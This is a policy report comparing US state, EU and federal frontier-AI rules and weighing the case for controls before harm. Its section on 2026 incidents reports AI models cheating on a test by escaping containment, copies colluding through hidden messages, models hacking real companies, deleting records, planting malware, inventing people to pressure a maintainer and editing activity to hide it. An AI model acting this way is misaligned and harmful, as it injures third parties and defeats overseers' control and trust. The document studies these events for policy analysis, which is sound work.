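# Mandatory Controls on Frontier AI Before Harm Occurs: The Case and the Objections

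## What the controls are and what the law already requires

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Its developer trains it on very broad data, and it can write software, answer scientific questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies build frontier models, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The abilities that make these models useful could also help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power grid, and a model might act in ways its developer neither intended nor noticed. Some governments, researchers and AI companies therefore want the law to bind developers before serious harm occurs, since nobody could undo a large enough failure. Opponents reply that such rules would cost too much, come too soon, fail in practice or give officials power they could abuse.

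The dispute is over pre-emptive controls, which are legal duties that apply before any harm has occurred. The alternative is to let developers proceed and make them pay penalties or damages if harm occurs. Most dangerous activities are subject to both. Drivers, for example, must obey speed limits and can also be sued after a crash.

### Three forms of control

An engineering standard is a written requirement for how a system is built, tested or performs, precise enough that someone can check compliance. In aircraft certification, for example, a manufacturer must show the aviation authority that an airliner's design meets written requirements, such as that the wings bear a stated load, before the airliner carries passengers. An AI equivalent might specify a set of hazardous requests and the share of them that a model must refuse.

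An audit is an independent check of a developer's systems and practices against a standard, with access to non-public information. In a financial audit, for example, an outside accountant examines ledgers that shareholders cannot see and reports whether the company's published accounts follow the accounting rules, but does not certify that the business is a good one. Similarly, an AI audit can establish only whether a developer met the standard, so its usefulness depends largely on how good the standard is.

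Real-time monitoring means continuously checking what a model, its users or its developer is doing, so that someone can intervene while it happens. Bank supervisors monitor firms this way, using standing access to examine a bank while it trades and demand changes before it fails. With AI, officials may monitor the company, as in banking, or software may monitor the model itself and halt it partway through an attack.

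### Compulsory, early, and able to stop a release

People often confuse three questions about any such rule: whether it is compulsory, whether it applies before harm, and whether anyone can use it to stop a release. A rule can meet one or two of these tests without meeting all three. A company's pledge to hire an auditor applies before harm but is not binding. A duty to report a fatal accident is compulsory but applies only after the harm. A duty to publish a risk assessment on release day is compulsory and applies before harm, but nobody can use it to stop the release, whatever the assessment contains.

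The law needs something more to hold a model back. One device is a release gate, which bars a developer from releasing or using a model until it has met a stated requirement. Another is a power to order a model off the market after release, perhaps early enough to prevent the harm. The US federal government currently relies on voluntary pledges, which are not pre-emptive controls under the definition above.

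### The state laws in the United States

Three American states have passed frontier safety laws, but as of December 2026 only California's is in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the state's online legal code. Its wording comes from an amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed and replaced the original version. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, that Governor JB Pritzker signed the third law, Illinois's SB 315, on July 6, 2026. It also takes effect on January 1, 2027, but its heaviest duties don't apply until 2028.

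The three statutes share their main definitions almost word for word. A frontier model is one whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "large frontier developer" is a company that has trained or begun to train such a model and that, with its affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind: the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. (Levi and colleagues attribute a 100-person threshold and a $100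 million test for computing costs to New York. Both belong to the version that the legislature repealed.)

Under SB 53 a large frontier developer must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". The document has to describe how the company approaches ten matters. They include:

- the thresholds it uses to decide that a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, and the safeguards it then applies;
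- its use of outside evaluators;
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up the model;
- the risks of its own internal use of its models.

Before or when it releases a new model, the company must publish a transparency report that summarizes its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' role in them. It must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

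The most important feature of SB 53 is that the developer writes the standard. The law contains no capability threshold, required test or minimum safeguard. It requires the company to state its own and makes departing from them a violation. The company may even loosen its framework if it publishes the new text and a justification within 30 days. Major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, according to the legislature's findings, and SB 53 makes those promises enforceable. But it is much weaker than an airworthiness requirement, because a company's duties are only as demanding as its own framework. The company may also publish its transparency report at the same time as the model, which leaves officials no time to read it first.

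The statutes also require developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours in all three states if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, so in practice most of the reporting duty begins after harm. Theft of model weights, tampering with them, and loss of control of a model count if they lead to death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized also counts. The only trigger that requires no injury or damage is a model deceiving its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Several developers, including Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, disclosed in 2026 that models under test had reached outside systems (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump,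 Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Under the statutes' wording, if nobody is hurt, such an episode is reportable only if it involves this kind of deception.

California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow the same for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. These penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must still publish a short transparency report, report incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk, but the clauses set no fine for failing to do so.

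New York's law follows California's closely, with a few additions. Developers must describe "in detail" how they handle each matter in the framework. A new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which oversees the state's banks and insurers, will receive the reports and can write further rules on reporting and publication. The law gives the office no right to inspect a developer or test a model, so its powers fall short of the bank-style supervision that its location might suggest.

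Under New York's law, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the office's costs. The statement covers ownership, addresses and contact persons, but not the safety of the model. The penalty for going without one is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 over a full year, plus the unpaid costs. Illinois has the same rule with the same daily penalty, and neither rule gives the state the power to block a dangerous model.

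Illinois also requires an audit, and is the first state to do so. Starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after first qualifying as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, a company must hire an independent third party to audit it every year. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* bars the auditor and the developer from holding a financial interest in each other and forbids payment that depends on the result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, but the developer can require that the review take place on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general are also entitled to the redacted copy, but the act does not require the developer to give them the full report.

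The Illinois auditor must determine whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's duties on frameworks, reports and disclosure, and must assess its internal controls. Since the developer writes the framework, much of the audit will test whether the company followed its own rules. The auditor does not have to judge whether those rules are good enough. The FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, would require auditors to do so, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). Illinois also does not license its auditors, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* points out.

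The Illinois framework duty also starts in 2028. The transparency reports are due in January 2027 with the rest of the act, since the statute does not apply the 2028 date to them, though the memorandum by Levi and colleagues can be read as saying that it does. In all three states, a developer can meet the incident-reporting duty by following a federal rule that the state has recognized as equivalent. In Illinois, such a rule can replace the whole act, but only if it requires comparable audits.

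### The European Union

The European Union's AI Act is the only law discussed here that lets officials act against a model on safety grounds. It applies to providers of general-purpose AI models and puts heavier duties on those whose models carry "systemic risk", which the European Commission also calls the most advanced models. Since August 2, 2025, these providers have had to notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model, and to assess and mitigate its systemic risks. Every general-purpose provider must also adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

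The Commission could not enforce any of this against model providers for the first year. Its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* states that the Commission, acting through its AI Office, can request information, request access to a model to evaluate it, require measures to reduce risk, and impose fines. It can also request that a provider restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, the maximum is €300 million, which is a higher order of magnitude than any fine in the American statutes.

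Providers must notify the AI Office under the Act but do not need its approval, so a model can reach the market before the Office has formed a view of it. The Office describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as its first choice of tool, and says it may use its formal powers where dialogue is not enough. Much of the substance is in a Code of Practice for general-purpose models, which most of the relevant providers have signed and are using to assess and mitigate systemic risk. Signing is optional, but the duties in the Act also bind companies that do not sign.

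The EU has meanwhile delayed the AI Act's rules for "high-risk" systems until 2027 and 2028, according to the Hellenic Copyright Organization's summary of a Commission press release. These rules cover particular uses of AI, such as screening job applicants. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, published while the delay was still a proposal, noted that the delay would not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose models.

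### The voluntary measures in the United States

The US federal government has chosen voluntary cooperation over mandatory controls, first in an executive order and then in an agreement with the companies. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order dated June 2, gave federal agencies 60 days to create a classified set of tests and a voluntary framework. The tests measure how good AI models are at cyber operations and help the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model in development meets that description, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who will get it early.

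The order allows the government access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. The public may get the model later still, so commentators are slightly inaccurate when they describe this, as they often do, as testing before public release. Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that offered a week would be within the terms. The designation depends on cyber capability alone, so a model with worrying biology capabilities but ordinary hacking skills would not qualify. The order also rules out reading its section on frontier models as authorizing a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models.

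The agreement followed on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and leaders of six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's term for AI. It runs to two pages. According to Mascellino, it provides for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models:

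1. internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and any tendency to break into other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent external auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing;
4. an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and sees that the company fixes what they find.

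The Accord creates no new regulatory requirement. It says that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves.

It originally had no dates. On December 3 the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on some, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, it is to have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and it "will aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.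 The order is also odd, since the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards. Because those standards are internal, each company writes much of what it will be examined against, as in California.

### The instruments compared

None of the five American instruments gives an official the power to keep a frontier model off the market because it is unsafe.

| Instrument | Who is covered | What is required before release | Who checks | Can a release be blocked? |
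|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations; fullest duties above $500 million in revenue | Transparency report, before or at release; large developers also need a published framework and must summarize their risk assessments | No required auditor; Office of Emergency Services receives reports; attorney general enforces | No |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York; academic research at accredited New York universities exempt | As in California; large developers must also file a disclosure statement and pay a share of costs | No required auditor; office in the Department of Financial Services; attorney general enforces | Not on safety grounds; deploying without the filing is unlawful, at $1,000 a day |
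| Illinois SB 315 (from January 1, 2027) | Same thresholds | Transparency report, and a filing and fee for large developers, from 2027; framework from 2028 | Independent auditor every year from 2028; state emergency management agency; attorney general enforces | Not on safety grounds; same filing rule and daily penalty as New York |
| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2, 2026) | Providers of general-purpose models; heavier duties for the most advanced | For the most advanced: notice to the Commission during development, and assessment and mitigation of systemic risk | The Commission, through its AI Office | No approval needed; the Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall |
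| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | Developers that choose to take part, with models the National Security Agency designates for cyber capability | Nothing compulsory; optional government access for up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | National Security Agency, with other federal agencies | No; the order authorizes no licensing or preclearance |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Six signatory companies | Nothing compulsory; pledged monitoring of models during training and deployment | Internal team, external auditor and board committee | No |

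## The case for acting before harm occurs

None of the American measures lets an official hold back a dangerous model, and advocates of stronger controls want lawmakers to close that gap before a serious accident. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Some failures of a frontier model would be catastrophic, and nobody could reverse them.
2. Competition stops any single company from slowing down enough to prevent such a failure.
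3. Companies' voluntary safety promises bend under the same pressure.
4. Therefore someone outside the companies must set binding rules, and those rules must apply before release.

The case for imposing controls before harm occurs depends on the harm being irreversible. After most accidents, a court can make the company at fault compensate the victims, and the prospect of paying encourages companies to be careful. This works badly for a catastrophe, because compensation cannot reverse deaths and a company worth $1 trillion that caused $10 trillion in damage could pay for at most a tenth of it.

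Competition is the reason for a rule imposed from outside the companies. Suppose two companies have models ready to release, and three more months of testing would make both models safer. If both companies wait, neither loses customers to the other, but if only one waits, it loses customers and the public still faces the risk from its rival's model. Each company therefore has a reason to release early, even if both would prefer that both wait. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a rule that binds both companies removes it.

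Someone could accept that a catastrophe is possible and still oppose mandatory controls. They might think that companies already have enough reason to be careful, or that the controls would not work.

### From transparency to the aviation model

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early and detailed version of the argument. Its contributors included staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, although the paper notes that not every contributor endorsed every claim. The paper gives three reasons for rules aimed at the most capable models. Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly and go unnoticed. Developers cannot reliably prevent people from misusing a model once it is in wide use. And models can spread quickly, which lets people get around the safeguards. The last reason is a large part of why a mistake might be permanent, since nobody can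 recall every copy of a model that strangers have already downloaded.

Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. They wanted a process for setting safety standards, a duty to report to regulators, and a way to enforce compliance, possibly through a licensing system or a supervisory authority that could punish violations. They also warned against overregulation and conceded that the models in use in 2023 did not yet appear to have the severely dangerous capabilities they had in mind, so the case then rested largely on a forecast.

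Three years later, in June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the forecast had come true. He also explains why he had not asked for binding rules earlier. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, Anthropic could see that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or might misbehave on its own, but nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. A law written then could have imposed pointless paperwork while missing the worst dangers. He cites the Collingridge dilemma, the observation that people often cannot foresee a technology's effects until it is too late to manage them easily. Anthropic therefore supported transparency laws, including those in California, New York and Illinois, hoping that lawmakers would later learn from the disclosures what to regulate.

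He changed his mind mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose hacking abilities he thinks could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security. He now wants the government to regulate frontier models roughly as the US Federal Aviation Administration regulates airplanes. Under Anthropic's proposal, a qualified third party would have to test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could then block a model that posed an unacceptable risk in one of those areas. Developers would also have to protect their model weights and report safety incidents promptly.

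Amodei had long expected to want something like this. He changed his mind about whether anyone knew enough to write the rules, and his evidence on that point is uneven. The cyber risk had already appeared when he wrote, but he says only that biological risks "may soon follow" and that serious autonomy risks may not be far behind. Yet his proposal would require tests for all three at once. A critic could ask why the argument for waiting, which he accepted in 2024, no longer applies to the risks he is still forecasting. His best answer is that AI now improves faster than Congress legislates, so if Congress waits until each danger is definite, it will pass the law after the danger has arrived.

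He writes that AI systems may need stricter rules than these if they come to resemble nuclear materials more than airplanes, but he does not think lawmakers should adopt such rules before the evidence supports them.

### How much risk the controls would have to remove

Whether such rules are worthwhile depends partly on arithmetic. Suppose the controls cost $20 billion a year, counting both compliance and the value of anything they delay, and suppose the catastrophe they are meant to prevent would cost $10 trillion. Both figures are only illustrative. The controls break even when their yearly cost equals the loss they prevent on average:

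reduction in yearly probability = yearly cost of controls ÷ cost of the catastrophe

If the controls cost $20 billion a year and a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, the controls pay for themselves if they cut the yearly probability of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points ($20 billion divided by $10 trillion), for example from 1 percent to 0.7 percent. A cut of exactly 0.2 points would prevent one such catastrophe every 500 years on average.

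The answer depends heavily on the size of the loss:

| Cost of the catastrophe | Cut in yearly probability needed to justify $20 billion a year |
|---|---|
| $1 billion | Impossible: the controls cost 20 times the loss |
| $1 trillion | 2 percentage points |
| $10 trillion | 0.2 percentage points |
| $100 trillion | 0.02 percentage points |

The $1 billion in the first row is the state laws' threshold for catastrophic damage. One such incident a year could not justify controls this expensive. The case for controls therefore depends on either making them cheaper or showing that they could prevent a much larger disaster.

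Controls are also worth their cost only if the risk is large enough to begin with. In the $10 trillion case, they must lower the yearly probability of harm by at least 0.2 percentage points. If that probability is 1 percent without controls, they must remove a fifth of it. If it is 0.1 percent, even perfect controls would cost more than the expected losses they prevent.

The obvious objection is that nobody knows these probabilities. No frontier model has caused a catastrophe, so there is no record from which to calculate a rate, as an insurer does for house fires. And if the imagined loss is large enough, almost any chance of it will justify almost any rule. If human extinction is valued at $10 quadrillion, the break-even cut falls to one in 500,000 a year, which is too small for any study to detect. The same reasoning would support banning AI altogether, but it would also support the opposite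 policy, since someone could always suggest a one-in-500,000 chance that a delayed model would have prevented an extinction. Philosophers call the general problem Pascal's mugging, after a thought experiment in which a stranger persuades a man to hand over his wallet by promising him an absurdly large reward.

Advocates can reply that irreversibility matters even when the probabilities are rough. Suppose a company can release a model today or test it for three months first, and the delay would cost society $5 billion in lost benefits. There is one chance in 1,000 that the model has a flaw that would cause $10 trillion in damage, and the tests would find it. The expected loss from releasing today is $10 billion, so it is better to test. Now suppose someone could shut the model down once the flaw appeared and limit the damage to $100 billion. The expected loss falls to $100 million, and the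 tests are no longer worth the delay. The chance of a flaw is the same in both cases, but in the second there is still time to act after the trouble starts. Economists use the term "option value" for the benefit of keeping a choice open until more is known.

This is a good reason to give irreversible losses extra attention, but it does not fully answer the objection. Whether waiting is worthwhile in the example still depends on the probability of the loss. At one chance in 10,000, the expected loss from releasing today would be $1 billion, and waiting would be a mistake. Delay also has no option value unless the tests reveal something. And delay can itself cause irreversible losses, such as the death of a patient waiting for a drug that AI would have helped to discover.

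Keeping options open can also be a reason for weaker rules. Amodei describes the earlier transparency laws, and export controls on chips, as policies that "preserve optionality", because they prepared for a fast response without committing anyone to a particular form of regulation. This reasoning supported disclosure in 2024, but it supports a release gate in 2026 only if the danger has become more likely or the remedy is better understood.

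So advocates do best when they argue that the danger is already substantial rather than rely on minuscule chances. They gained some evidence for that argument in the summer of 2026.

### The incidents of 2026

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had broken out of an isolated environment during an internal test of their hacking ability. They had then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data, apparently to find the answers to the test. OpenAI's fuller account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), attributes the breach mainly to a research model that the company never intended to release. Copies of the model that OpenAI meant to keep separate had found a way to exchange messages, which they used to share discoveries and divide up the work.

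The models obtained some private data and credentials from Hugging Face and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. They also used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its own systems, and disclosed it on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on July 19, and the company connected the two events the next day. But an OpenAI team had noticed the unauthorized messages and internet access seven weeks earlier, in late May.

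OpenAI, which called the incident a "warning shot", concluded that the models were trying to cheat on the test and persisted when they could not solve it. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the copies discussed during the incident. Some copies refused to take part, while others dropped their objections after another copy sent a message approving the attack.

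The disclosure prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. On July 30 it described three cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and it later found a fourth. In all four, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Irregular, an outside testing company, had built the test environments.

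- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. It obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's data. Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records.
- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library, where it remained for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. The model then used credentials from a security company to enter more of that company's systems.
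- An unreleased research model broke into a company's application but stopped after recognizing that the target was real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it could not abort its task. This happened in January 2026, and Anthropic discovered it only in August.

At first Anthropic judged the three cases closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developer intends. The models' written reasoning often described the real targets as simulated, and Anthropic largely accepted those statements. In September it withdrew that explanation, finding that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. When researchers replayed the Mythos 5 case with stronger signs that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.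 The research model may have stopped by chance, since it continued in most replays.

Anthropic found no coordination between models in these cases, no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt by the models to hide their actions. It also searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Still, this was a substantial correction to make in two months, which somewhat strengthens the case for having outsiders investigate such incidents. However, Anthropic corrected the error itself and has since given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to conduct its own review.

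The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, also had an incident in late July. No model escaped, because AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, models took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Mythos 5 took its actions in nine of its 43 runs, or about one in five, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

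In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, but it noted that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on an alert human. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reconstructed the test in simulation for a follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). They found that Mythos 5 often attacked even in scenarios where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They got similar results with other companies' models.

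Much less is public about the remaining cases. Meta confirmed on August 5 that one of its models had hacked another company during testing, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular, the company that had built Anthropic's tests. NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not give more details about what the model did, so outsiders cannot judge the harm. Google also confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express reported in September that three companies were involved.

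The incidents show that frontier models can take harmful actions that nobody directed, that some of the best-equipped organizations in the field failed to contain them, and that a developer may not notice for months. The argument, available before July 2026, that loss of control is purely theoretical no longer holds.

But the published accounts report no deaths or injuries, and no damage near the $1 billion specified in the state laws. The models had been asked to hack, and the tests ran without the usual safeguards. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure in the test could fall more than a hundredfold under the settings it uses for ChatGPT. Rates also varied enormously with the setup. Anthropic's first review found six problem runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, compared with one in five for Mythos 5 at AISI, where the internet was open by design and some of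 the tasks were misconfigured. No one can calculate a yearly probability of a $10 trillion disaster from these numbers. The reports should raise a reasonable person's estimate of it, but they don't establish whether that estimate should be above or below 0.2 percent.

### Whether competition and weak promises were to blame

The incidents are weaker evidence for the claims about competition. OpenAI already had software that checked its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehavior. It used the software on many training runs and most internal coding work, but not on the tests in question. The company estimates that the current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. No law required OpenAI to use the software. After the incident, the company made such monitoring compulsory for training and tests in which models of this capability use tools.

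This fits the advocates' view that voluntary precautions have gaps which companies close only after an accident, but it does not show that competition caused the gap. AISI sells no models and has no competitors, yet it too left internet access open and had no live monitoring designed for the test. It admits that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Rapid progress and ordinary lapses can therefore produce the same failure without commercial pressure, and a rule that only slowed every company equally would not necessarily have prevented it.

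OpenAI's response also complicates the claim that no company can slow down alone. It paused part of the training of its latest models and moved staff to safety and security work. On August 26 its largest planned training run of this kind was still on hold, and OpenAI reported significant costs and delays to its research. So a leading company can pause some of its training, at least for some weeks. But OpenAI did so after its models had attacked another company and the whole industry knew about it, and it chose for itself what to pause and when to resume. Advocates are concerned about companies that have had no accident and would have to accept the same costs and delays because of a warning.

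Anthropic supports a "coordinated, verifiable approach" to the pace of frontier development because, it says, safety research needs time to keep up. A company that could comfortably slow down alone would have less need for coordination, so Anthropic's position is evidence of competitive pressure, though only indirect evidence.

Politicians drew stronger conclusions. Within two days of OpenAI's disclosure, House members had proposed two bills (Reuters, *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident, lawmakers propose 'kill switch'*, 2026). One would let federal officials order a shutdown when a model gets out of control, and the other would require independent security audits of the most powerful models. A letter about the Meta case, which the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) released in August, argues that Congress cannot wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting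 federal standards for testing, containment and disclosure.

The broadest demand came on September 16 in a letter to the Senate from 20 organizations and five individuals. The signatories include Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Institute for Family Studies, so support extends well beyond groups that specialize in AI safety. They want the government, not the companies, to set binding standards for advanced AI, and they ask for mandatory independent audits and a federal law that leaves states free to go further. They also want more examination of models before deployment but, unlike Amodei, do not explicitly ask for a power to block a model.

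The letter treats voluntary commitments as inadequate because companies decide how far they go. The same is true of the White House Accord, which followed 13 days later. The letter also accuses companies of repeatedly breaking the public's trust and of not being fully open about loss-of-control incidents. But it does not name a company that weakened its written safety policy to keep up with a rival, though the argument about competition implies that some companies would do this. Comparing successive versions of each company's policy would show whether a threshold rose or a safeguard disappeared, and the notices of changes that California now requires should make this easier. However, a company could loosen a rule because it understands the risk better, so its stated reasons would need scrutiny too.

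The incidents also fit poorly with the last step of the argument, that the rules must apply before release. OpenAI's main model was a research prototype that the company was never going to release to the public. Requiring approval before release would not have stopped it from attacking Hugging Face, but a rule on how companies contain and monitor models during testing might have. Compulsory outside testing would also mean more tests in environments like Irregular's and AISI's, and a badly isolated test can itself cause harm. Passing a test would not necessarily be strong evidence that a model is safe. Anthropic reports that its own checks before release gave no warning of misbehavior this severe, because it had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed real and simulated clues and had no permitted solution.

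## The case against rules set before harm occurs

An opponent of mandatory controls can cite that failure. Anthropic had full access to its own model and strong reasons to find its faults, yet it did not know which test to run. A government office writing test requirements years before the models are built would probably do worse.

The leading opponents want courts, existing laws and stronger defenses to deal with AI's harms as they appear. They do not claim that AI is harmless, but they distrust rules that make developers ask permission first.

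### What officials can know, and when

The economist Friedrich Hayek gave the classic form of this argument in 1945. He wrote that a central planner cannot run an economy well because the necessary knowledge is scattered among millions of people, and much of it is local, short-lived and hard to write down. For example, a shopkeeper knows which customers pay late, but no ministry's statistics include this. Prices let people act on such knowledge without reporting it to anyone. Critics call it the knowledge problem when officials who write regulations face the same difficulty.

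A disclosure law can help officials learn more of what a developer's engineers know about a frontier model. But nobody yet knows what millions of users will do with the model, so officials who write detailed rules have to guess. If they guess wrong, the real danger remains, and companies spend effort on following the rules that they could have spent on addressing that danger.

Hayek's argument applies only partly to frontier AI. Only a few companies build frontier models, so an inspector would not have to consult millions of people. And the price of a chatbot subscription does not reflect the risk to people who never bought one.

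In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, it is easy to control but its harms are hard to foresee, and by the time the harms are clear, it is hard to control. A city in 1910 could easily have kept cars out of its center, but few people foresaw smog. By 1960 everyone could see the smog, but people in whole suburbs had no other way to get to work. Opponents of early AI rules stress the difficulty of foreseeing harms, while advocates stress the difficulty of acting later. Amodei has used the first argument to explain why he did not want binding rules in 2024 and the second to explain why he wants them now.

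The Collingridge dilemma cannot settle the dispute, because laws also become hard to change once agencies, auditors and companies depend on them. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct. This advice supports rules that expire unless lawmakers renew them. It also supports more caution about models that anyone can download than about models that a developer runs on its own servers and can switch off.

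### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, has argued for decades that innovators should not need prior approval. He calls this permissionless innovation, and in the R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview* he describes it as "freedom as applied to technological innovation". He contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he calls the "mother, may I" approach. He argues that people learn what a technology does mainly by using it, and that rules against trying it prevent this learning.

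Approval systems are also biased toward delay. When an official approves a product that kills people, everyone can see the victims, but the people who die waiting for a useful product are usually invisible. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* uses beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, as an example. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first of them three years after it became available in Europe, and took years longer to approve it for high blood pressure. The essay cites expert estimates that attribute thousands of deaths a year to such delays.

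The comparison is fair but incomplete, because the same agency also kept thalidomide off the American market while the drug was causing severe birth defects elsewhere. Its approval process could protect people as well as delay drugs because drug trials measure something definite. If officials had no equally good test for dangerous AI models, an approval system would delay models without protecting the public.

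Thierer would still leave victims with a remedy. The R Street Institute's *Testimony in Review* reports that he told Congress in 2025 that every state already has generally applicable laws for real-world harms from AI. It quotes the Massachusetts attorney general's office on consumer protection, discrimination and data security. In *How a Learning Period Moratorium Can Address Premature Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, he also proposes a "learning period", a moratorium to prevent premature AI regulation.

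Thierer's principle, as the R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarizes it, is that experimentation should proceed unless a technology poses a concrete, near-term threat. Models that have already broken into other companies' systems look like a concrete threat, though not yet a catastrophic one. Hacking is already a crime, but the main federal hacking statute punishes people who gain access intentionally, so it fits badly when nobody meant the model to attack. Someone could therefore accept Thierer's principle and still support a rule on how companies contain models during hacking tests. The case for applying the exception to biological weapons is weaker, because much of it still rests on forecasts.

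Thierer and Thielman (2026), in *The Sanders-Casar "Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act" is AI Authoritarianism*, object to a much more drastic proposal, a bill that would pause AI development indefinitely, create a cabinet-level department to control the technology and allow prison sentences of up to 20 years. They warn of damage to growth, national security and free speech. These are serious objections to that bill, but they are much weaker against the annual audit that Illinois will require.

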